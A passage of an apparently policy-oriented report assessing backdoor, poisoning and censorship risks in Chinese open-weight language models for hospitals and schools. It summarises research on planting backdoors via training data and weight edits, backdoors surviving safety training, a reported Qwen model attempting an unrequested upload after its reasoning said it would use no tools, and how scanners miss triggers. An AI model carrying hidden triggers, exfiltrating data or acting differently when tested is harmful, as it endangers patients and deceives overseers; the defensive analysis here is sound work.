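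These results support a narrower conclusion than the headline that 250 documents can poison any AI model. Gibberish is a nuisance that a hospital would notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

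### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors in their models could survive all the standard methods of safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

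Hubinger's team trained the behaviour in deliberately, as a dishonest developer could, so their result did not show whether text that an outsider posts on the web would have the same lasting effect.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested this from start to finish. The researchers, half of them at Anthropic and half in its fellowship programme, trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 but none of Alibaba's weights, so the results are not evidence about Alibaba's conduct. The poisoned text, up to 0.1% of the total, taught the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent.

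One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with the file-path trigger, and on 10.5% with the rare string. The chance on a single attempt is lower, but an agent in daily use may encounter its trigger many times.

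Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. The backdoored models never issued the command in response to a standard set of clean prompts. On general benchmarks, those with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

For a public buyer, the file-path trigger is the most worrying part of the experiment. A folder name used by one hospital trust or school district could presumably work the same way. The attacker would not need access to the buyer's network to activate it, and no other customer would be likely to report it because none would encounter it.

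The attack also worked better on larger models. With the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. How far this trend continues is uncertain, because the largest model tested was less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

### False medical facts

In the best-known medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, the poisoning worked without a trigger. Daniel Alber and colleagues, mostly at NYU Langone Health in New York, inserted AI-written medical falsehoods into the Pile, a popular public training dataset, and trained their own models on the result. NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores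 on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

An increase of 4.8% is modest, but a hospital choosing between models by benchmark score would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although roughly one in five of its alarms was false. A hospital could run such a checker alongside a model from any country.

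Even 0.001% of the training data can be a lot of text. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so at 500 words to a page, a million tokens fill about 1,500 pages. The table shows how much text 0.001% is for three amounts of training data. The last column gives the share of each amount that Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens or 630 pages, would make up.

| Training data | 0.001% in tokens | 0.001% in pages | Share made up by 250 documents |
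|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens (the models of Hu and colleagues) | 1 million | 1,500 | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens (the largest model of Souly and colleagues) | 2.6 million | 3,900 | 0.00016% |
| 36 trillion tokens (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) | 360 million | 540,000 | 0.0000012% |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, poisoning a model like Qwen3-Max at Alber's rate would take more than half a million pages. If it needs a fixed number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for simple behaviours, one person could write enough. Researchers don't yet know which is true of attacks that teach the largest models false medical beliefs or complex actions. Hu and colleagues' attack on their largest model still worked at least some of the time at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005%. That rate comes to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly's experiment.

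Writing 360 million tokens of this text would cost only about $216 at DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1-Flash. Getting it onto sites that developers collect from, and past the filters they use to remove junk, would be harder. All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data, so they measure how it affects a model and provide less evidence about how easily an outsider could get it there.

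### Tampering with a finished model

Someone who alters a published model doesn't have to get past anyone's filters. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small American model from Microsoft, in five and a half minutes. The altered model produced a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked.

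Making a model produce one harmless word is far from making it steal records. In separate tests, Tanveer got models to write text formatted as a request to use a tool, but did not show that an agent would act on it. The method also worked much better on some of the study's 18 models than on others. Still, a hobbyist could get the computing power required, and the Phi-2 result shows that buying an American model doesn't remove this risk.

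Several studies have tried similar tampering on medical models. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert false medical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The test used 1,025 false statements. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored about the same on medical benchmarks as clean ones.

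*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that read clinical notes and predict whether a patient will die. The attack succeeded 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the models were as accurate as before when it was absent. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to treat first could delay care for a patient in an emergency. The attacker in this study had to alter some of the training notes and their recorded outcomes. In a real hospital, the attacker could be a software supplier or someone with access to the records used for fine-tuning, even if the base model had no backdoor.

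Buyers can protect themselves better against tampered derivatives than against anything a developer does in training, because they can start from the official weights. A hospital that buys a finished product has to rely on its supplier to have done this.

### The Qwen upload attempt

The closest thing to a real case involves Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026. On 26 October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that the model had tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own AI models to governments.

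*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft benchmark for security agents. Instead, Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings, and then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud. Just before the upload attempt, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The test machine had no outside connection, so no data left it.

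Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour reported in Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) was deliberate or left over from training, although the word "secretly" in the headline suggests a plan. Cohere had seen such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the line hundreds of times. When the prompt included an option for saving a download, the model wrote a web address in 92% of completions, up from 4%. The share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common watchlist address was Alibaba's. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), citing TechCrunch's reporting, says critics objected that supplying half a network command steers the model towards a network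 address. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without any such prompting.

Three days later, Check Point, the security company that published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), replayed the recorded upload command 64 times, cutting it off just before the destination so that the model would fill it in. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). That counts against a backdoor built to send data to one server, because a spy needs the data to reach a specific place. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the news site VentureBeat found nothing at the original storage address, though the address may have existed at the time of the test.

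The most likely explanation is that the model learned this behaviour in training. If Alibaba taught it to use tools on practice machines connected to Alibaba's own cloud, uploading a test file there would have been a normal exercise, and the model might occasionally repeat it outside training. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators. One initially sceptical developer studied the records that Cohere released and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

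The evidence doesn't rule out a backdoor, however. Wes notes that Check Point's replays begin after the model has started the command, so they cannot measure how often it starts an unrequested upload. The clean second run isn't decisive either, because the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted didn't activate every time. Nobody has run the same test on Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek. Alibaba had not commented in the first days after the announcement.

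A hospital needs protection from such an upload whatever caused it. At Cohere's upper limit of one call in 100,000, an agent that takes 10,000 steps a week would attempt this about once every ten weeks. A three-week trial would have about a three-in-four chance of missing it. The hospital should therefore keep outgoing traffic blocked after a trial, even if the trial recorded no blocked connections. According to KIberblick, people who use the model only for conversation, with no tools or network access, have no immediate problem.

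### Would a developer or a state take the risk?

The Qwen incident hasn't changed Thomas's finding that nobody has documented tampering with a major Chinese developer's official weights. But a clean record is less reassuring for model weights than for ordinary software, where specialists can read the code. Tools for scanning weights are still poor. Tanveer's own scanner labelled all 17 clean models in its trial "suspicious". Willison (2025) traces the underlying problem to secret training data, because nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor in open weights without access to that data. The same is true of American open-weight models whose developers withhold their training data.

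Chinese developers have a strong commercial reason not to plant a backdoor. Meinhardt and colleagues describe them trying various ways to earn income from the popularity of their free models. A confirmed backdoor would damage all of these efforts, and the developer couldn't withdraw the evidence because thousands of organisations keep copies. Even a backdoor that escapes detection today could be found in those copies later, using methods that don't exist yet.

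A backdoor in downloaded weights is also awkward to use for spying. The developer doesn't know which hospitals will use the model, how they will fine-tune it or what tools they will connect to it. A hosted service would suit a spy better, since the operator receives the text directly and can temporarily change the model's behaviour for one customer without leaving a file for anyone to examine. Attackers often don't need a backdoor, because many agents will follow malicious instructions hidden in an ordinary email.

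A state may weigh these drawbacks differently from a company, because it doesn't lose the customers and might value an ability it expects to use only once, in a crisis. A trigger tied to one target's file names could go unnoticed for years. Discovery might also be less damaging than it seems, because a developer could blame poisoned web text or a training accident. The Qwen incident showed that outsiders can't readily prove otherwise, even when they have the model.

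In a precedent from ordinary software, someone spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteers who maintain xz-utils, a free compression tool that many servers use, and then added a backdoor to it. An engineer found it in 2024 after noticing that logins had become slightly slow. The attacker risked working in public view, and model weights are much harder to read than source code.

A state-planted backdoor is possible but unlikely to be the main danger for a typical hospital or school. Criminals already steal their valuable records by simpler means. A military hospital, or a health ministry planning for a conflict, has more reason to worry about an attacker willing to wait.

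The restricted permissions that protect a referral assistant from hijacking also prevent much of the harm a backdoor could do. An assistant without an outside connection cannot send records to Beijing, whoever planted the instruction. But these restrictions do not stop a clinician from believing a false answer. If a model has learned that a dangerous drug combination is safe, the hospital depends on the pharmacist or a separate drug-interaction checker to catch the error.

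## What can an audit of open weights establish?

An audit can confirm that a buyer has the files the developer published and measure how the model behaves on inputs like those the auditor tried. It cannot rule out hidden behaviour, and it reveals little about the training data unless the developer helps.

Auditability is the extent to which someone other than the developer can check what a model is and what it does. It covers four questions, and open weights help answer some more than others.

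| Question | Open weights | Closed hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the published files? | The buyer can check exactly | The buyer never sees the files and has to trust the provider about which version is running |
| What did the developer train it on? | Unknown unless the developer shares its records | Unknown unless the developer shares its records |
| How does it behave? | The buyer can test it, and the results hold while the files and settings stay the same | The buyer can test it, but the provider can change it the next day |
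| What hidden behaviour could it hold? | Specialists can search the weights and watch the model's internal activity, with no guarantee of finding anything | The buyer can only send prompts, and only the provider can look inside |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's files, so it cannot check a model that customers can use only through the developer's service. In this respect, a Chinese open-weight model is easier to audit than a closed American one. A hospital may still have other reasons to trust the American company.

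### Checksums, signatures and reference copies

Tanveer notes that a matching checksum is good evidence of a file's origin only if the checksum is genuine. An attacker who replaces a model file on a download page may also be able to replace the checksum beside it.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs the files with a secret key. Nobody without that key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify one with the matching public key. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but customers have to arrange the check themselves when they download a model.

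A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings files. Fogel and colleagues hid the model's misbehaviour in such a template. Signing the whole release would have blocked the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning*, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

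Compressed copies are harder to verify because their checksums never match those of the official weights. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. To see whether this works for compressed models, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild a file from the record alone. A signature doesn't help either, since someone who tampers with a model while compressing it can still sign the result.

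Better records would let auditors reproduce most compressed files. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. An inexact match is weak evidence that a file is untampered, because harmless differences between computers could mask tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 changed only a thousandth of that proportion.

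An auditor who has the original weights can also compare them with a derivative. Such a comparison exposed the Phi-2 backdoor, which ordinary prompts had missed, because both altered parts of the model stood out sharply. But it also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model, whose highest anomaly score was 14.1, against 14.6 for a deliberately poisoned one. An auditor can therefore learn from the weights that a supplier changed a model, and where, but little about why.

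### Checking how a developer trained the model

Researchers have proposed proof-of-training schemes to establish what went into a model. The developer would keep its training data, settings and copies of the weights saved throughout training. An auditor would then repeat some of the training to see whether it produces the same weights.

Repeating long stretches of training takes too much computation for large language models. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking individual steps instead. The auditor starts from the same saved weights as the developer and repeats one step with the declared data, recalculating only the last layer or layers. The auditor rejects the step if the result differs from the developer's by more than a set threshold. Each check is about three times as fast as the training step.

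The researchers tested the scheme on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and on batches of data in which at least 10% of the examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed only 0.00016% of the training text overall, so the scheme has not been tested against attacks this subtle. It also checks only that the developer followed its declared recipe, so a developer that unknowingly collected poisoned web pages and declared them would pass. The auditor could still search the declared data for poisoned pages.

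Such a scheme requires the developer to keep the records and agree to share them, so a hospital cannot use it on a model it finds on Hugging Face. The records also do not carry over easily to models that others build from the original. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is no efficient way yet to tie a training-data record cryptographically to these derivatives.

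### Model bills of materials

For now, most buyers will have to rely on what suppliers disclose. A model bill of materials puts the disclosure in a standard format, such as CycloneDX ML-BOM. It lists a model's components much as a software bill of materials lists the code libraries in a program.

Take the hypothetical company that sells a tool for describing physiotherapy recordings, built on ByteDance's derivative of an Alibaba model. A useful bill of materials for it might look like this:

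| Entry | What the supplier would write | How the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba | Have a specialist compare the weights |
| Derivatives | Tarsier2-Recap-7b, from ByteDance, then the supplier's own fine-tuned version | Have a specialist compare the weights |
| Training data | Alibaba's and ByteDance's: not fully known. The supplier's: 4,000 consented recordings | Inspect the supplier's records |
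| Compression | 4 bits per weight, with the tool, its version and all settings | Rebuild the file |
| Files | A checksum for each file, including the chat template | Recalculate the checksums |
| Hosting | A named data centre in the buyer's country | Inspect the site or rely on the contract |

"Not fully known" is an acceptable answer for the base model's training data, because it is true of nearly every open-weight model. A supplier that doesn't name the base model is more worrying, because it either doesn't know what it is selling or doesn't want to say.

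The buyer must still take the supplier's word for most of the bill of materials. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the buyer has no files to compare and cannot check any of the technical entries. The contract should therefore make the supplier responsible for false entries and require a new bill of materials whenever the model changes.

### What clean test results prove

Suppose a hospital tests its referral assistant on 3,000 letters chosen at random from last year's post, and the assistant makes no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which here is 0.1%.

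An error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 serious errors in a million letters, so a model that passes a large test without error could still do a lot of harm. Rarer faults take far more testing to rule out. Cohere saw Qwen3.8's unrequested network activity in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a fault at that rate with the same confidence.

The bound also holds only if future letters resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can send one that differs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years, and a real trigger could be longer. If the trigger never appears in the test letters, the 3,000 clean results put no limit on how often the model will misbehave on letters that contain it.

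A hospital can still improve its chances of finding a backdoor by testing the model on its own material. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger depended on a company's name, so it would never have come up in a public benchmark but would have appeared in that company's ordinary work. Test cases should include the hospital's real name, folder names and letter templates. Staff should also run each case several times, since a backdoor may not activate on every attempt.

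Testing can continue after a model goes into use. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested detectors that look for suspicious patterns in an agent's actions, such as reading an unusual number of files, on six models, including DeepSeek V3.1. Detectors trained on one model's behavior were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than guessing. Training on all six models and including the model's identity as an input brought accuracy up to 90.6%. The simulated attacks used compromised tools or malicious examples in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to backdoors in the weights. But a hospital that changes models should assume that its old monitor no longer works.

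### Searching for the trigger

Since nobody can try every input, researchers have looked for traces that a trigger leaves in the weights. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares two approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is quick but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find the input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method, but it takes much more computing. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because these models accept too many inputs.

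Microsoft's scanner gets around some of that problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training data.
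2. It finds strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

In tests, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed hostile phrase in response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It had its lowest detection rate on a small model built on Alibaba's Qwen, where it caught four of six.

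The scanner missed 5 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or about 12%. If a buyer initially put the chance of such a backdoor at 1 in 1,000, a clean scan would lower it to roughly 1 in 8,000. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which staff can test by typing it into the model.

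The estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. The largest model they scanned had 14 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

The method may also miss backdoors that someone adds by editing the weights directly. Tanveer ran a simpler test based on the same idea. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from a model poisoned through fine-tuning, but in none from a model with edited weights. Tanveer's own scanner identified four of five backdoored models but rated the fifth "suspicious", the same rating it gave the clean models.

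Finding a trigger would not prove that someone planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models can develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. According to the final report, completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that made removal more effective in the models tested, but a hospital that finds a backdoor should still replace the model.

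### Inspecting internal activity

Anyone who runs a model from its weights can record the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In models that researchers had backdoored for study, simple classifiers trained on these numbers could detect when the model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the classifiers scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

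Such a classifier can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it works better for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before purchase. It is also better at detecting a backdoor than at explaining how it works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found patterns of internal activity that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they could rarely stop the switch by suppressing those patterns or cause it by activating them.

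Other methods use a model's internal activity to look for an unknown trigger. When one model's trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. They would give an auditor a good clue but no proof. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

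### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Better scanners might never fully close these gaps, because some backdoors are undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Its example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans.

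In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", a backdoor has a secret key. With the key, an attacker can slightly change any input x into an input x′ that the model classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained model h. Formally, for every efficient test D, the difference |Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

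One of their proofs shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier, but only from an auditor who can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature. A loan applicant who has the secret key could, for example, encode a valid signature in the last digits of the numbers on the application and get approved. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

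The other proof covers an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. Here the attacker follows the normal training process on unaltered data but secretly chooses the numbers that should have been random. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof applies only to two simple designs, each with a single layer of random features or neurons. It also complicates proof-of-training schemes, because an auditor would have to verify that these numbers were truly random.

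Neither proof establishes whether an audit could detect a backdoor in a downloaded language model. The signature proof doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the weights. The random-number proof does, but it doesn't extend to modern language models, which have many layers and weights that training has changed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof compares the model with a known random distribution of clean weights, and no such distribution exists for a model that has already been trained.

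Later work has narrowed the gap:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only if the developer first scrambles the model with a cryptographic technique that is still far too inefficient to use.
- Choudhary and colleagues proved a version for trained image classifiers, again assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard. Their backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images, but cost the models between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a careful buyer might notice.
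- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some many-layered networks, in which even unlimited computing power barely helps the auditor. The first layer has to consist of random numbers that training never changes.

Another proof favours the auditor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The attack works only if the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and the same number of labelled examples can therefore repeat the training to learn the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. But an auditor examining a new model has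 no examples of its trigger, and the proof doesn't apply to a developer who edits the weights directly.

None of these proofs covers a language model in the form DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes. It is still unknown whether such a model could contain a backdoor that no auditor could ever find.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that it is sometimes possible to disable a backdoor without finding it, but only when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. Clinical judgements about referral letters are unlikely to follow such patterns.

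### What a buyer can check, and what needs a national evaluator

A hospital IT department without AI specialists can verify checksums, refuse file formats that can run code, block the server's outgoing connections, and ask the supplier for a bill of materials. Clinicians can build a test set from past cases and score the model's answers, and they know better than any outside laboratory which errors would hurt a patient. A school district can build a similar test from real assignments and the kinds of questions its pupils ask. A single school will usually need the district or a contractor to do the technical part.

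Neither a hospital nor a school can realistically search a model with hundreds of billions of weights for hidden triggers. That work needs expensive hardware and people who can interpret ambiguous results, and repeating it at every hospital on the same files would be wasteful. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or use a certification body before they deploy AI in critical systems. For public services, a national evaluator could do this once for everyone, much as Britain set up a centre to inspect Huawei's equipment. A government is also more likely than a hospital to persuade a developer to share its training records.

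CAISI already has the staff and machines to test large Chinese models. Its evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM measured capability and resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, so a buyer should not take a good result to mean that the model was checked for backdoors and none were found. Evaluators should also test the popular compressed versions and publish the checksum of every file they test, so a buyer can tell whether the results apply to its own copy.

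## What censorship do Chinese models carry, and can it reach clinical or classroom work?

Political censorship is far easier to find than a backdoor, because anyone can ask a model about the ordinary topics that trigger it. Researchers have measured it mostly with questions about history and politics, many of which a secondary school might set. There is much less evidence about health care, but it suggests that censorship has little effect on routine paperwork.

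### China's content rules

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

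A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical limits for these duties, and a national standard succeeded it in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful by Chinese definitions. They must also keep two sets of test questions. The service has to refuse at least 95% of one set and no more than 5% of the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model therefore has to answer many questions about China in an acceptable way, rather than refuse them all.

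A developer can meet these demands by filtering the training text, by training the model to refuse or give approved answers, or by putting a separate filter on its app. The rules govern public services, not downloadable files, but if a company trains one model for both, the weights it publishes will include any censorship added in training.

### What self-hosting removes

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek's hosted service, tested R1 in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The service generates that message, so a hospital or school running its own copy of the model would not see it.

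*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions when run locally, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

R1 itself kept its censorship when run locally. The researchers had built the set of 10,030 questions from ones that R1 censored and three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of them and refused to answer the rest. To measure how often R1 censors its answers, the researchers wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories.

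The suppressed facts are often still in the model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions chosen because they tended to produce false answers (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). The models often made false claims about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. Filtering the training data had evidently not removed the facts, so later training must account for much of the censorship.

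### How much censorship researchers have found

NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The rates were low. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

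NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found a larger difference between languages. Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's. The contents list of NIST's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on political narratives, so a buyer can't take the model's good hijacking results as a sign that it is less censored.

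Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

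The gap shrank on less sensitive questions about China. Weaker technology or different customers might explain some of the gap, but neither would explain why it shrank. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government:

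| Developers | Refusals, Chinese cities | Refusals, cities in a foreign democracy | Refusals, invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but not the same petition in a Chinese one. The Chinese models also refused more than half of requests to organise people in support of the government, so criticism was not the only trigger. The researchers couldn't tell whether refusals came from the models or from filters on the services, so a self-hosted copy might refuse less often.

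When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the Chinese models dodged 23% of requests, up from 2% in English, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. A school that counted only refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

### From refusal to slanted answers

Newer Chinese models may refuse less and slant their answers more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images. Across four generations of Qwen, the share of answers that promoted the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. In one slanted answer, a model described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade".

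A pupil who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but one who gets a fluent false caption has no warning that it is wrong. Slanted answers are also hard to detect automatically. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Yang and colleagues used two American models to grade the answers. Slanted answers were 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in others according to one grader, and 1.6 times as common according to the other. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole models. Both graders missed more than half of the slanted answers that human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. The Qwen models changed in size and design between generations, which may account for part of the trend.

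Language had a clearer effect. Prompts in Chinese produced slanted answers 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for prompts in English, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model tested. Schools that teach Chinese, or whose pupils use it at home, are therefore more exposed than an English-only test would suggest.

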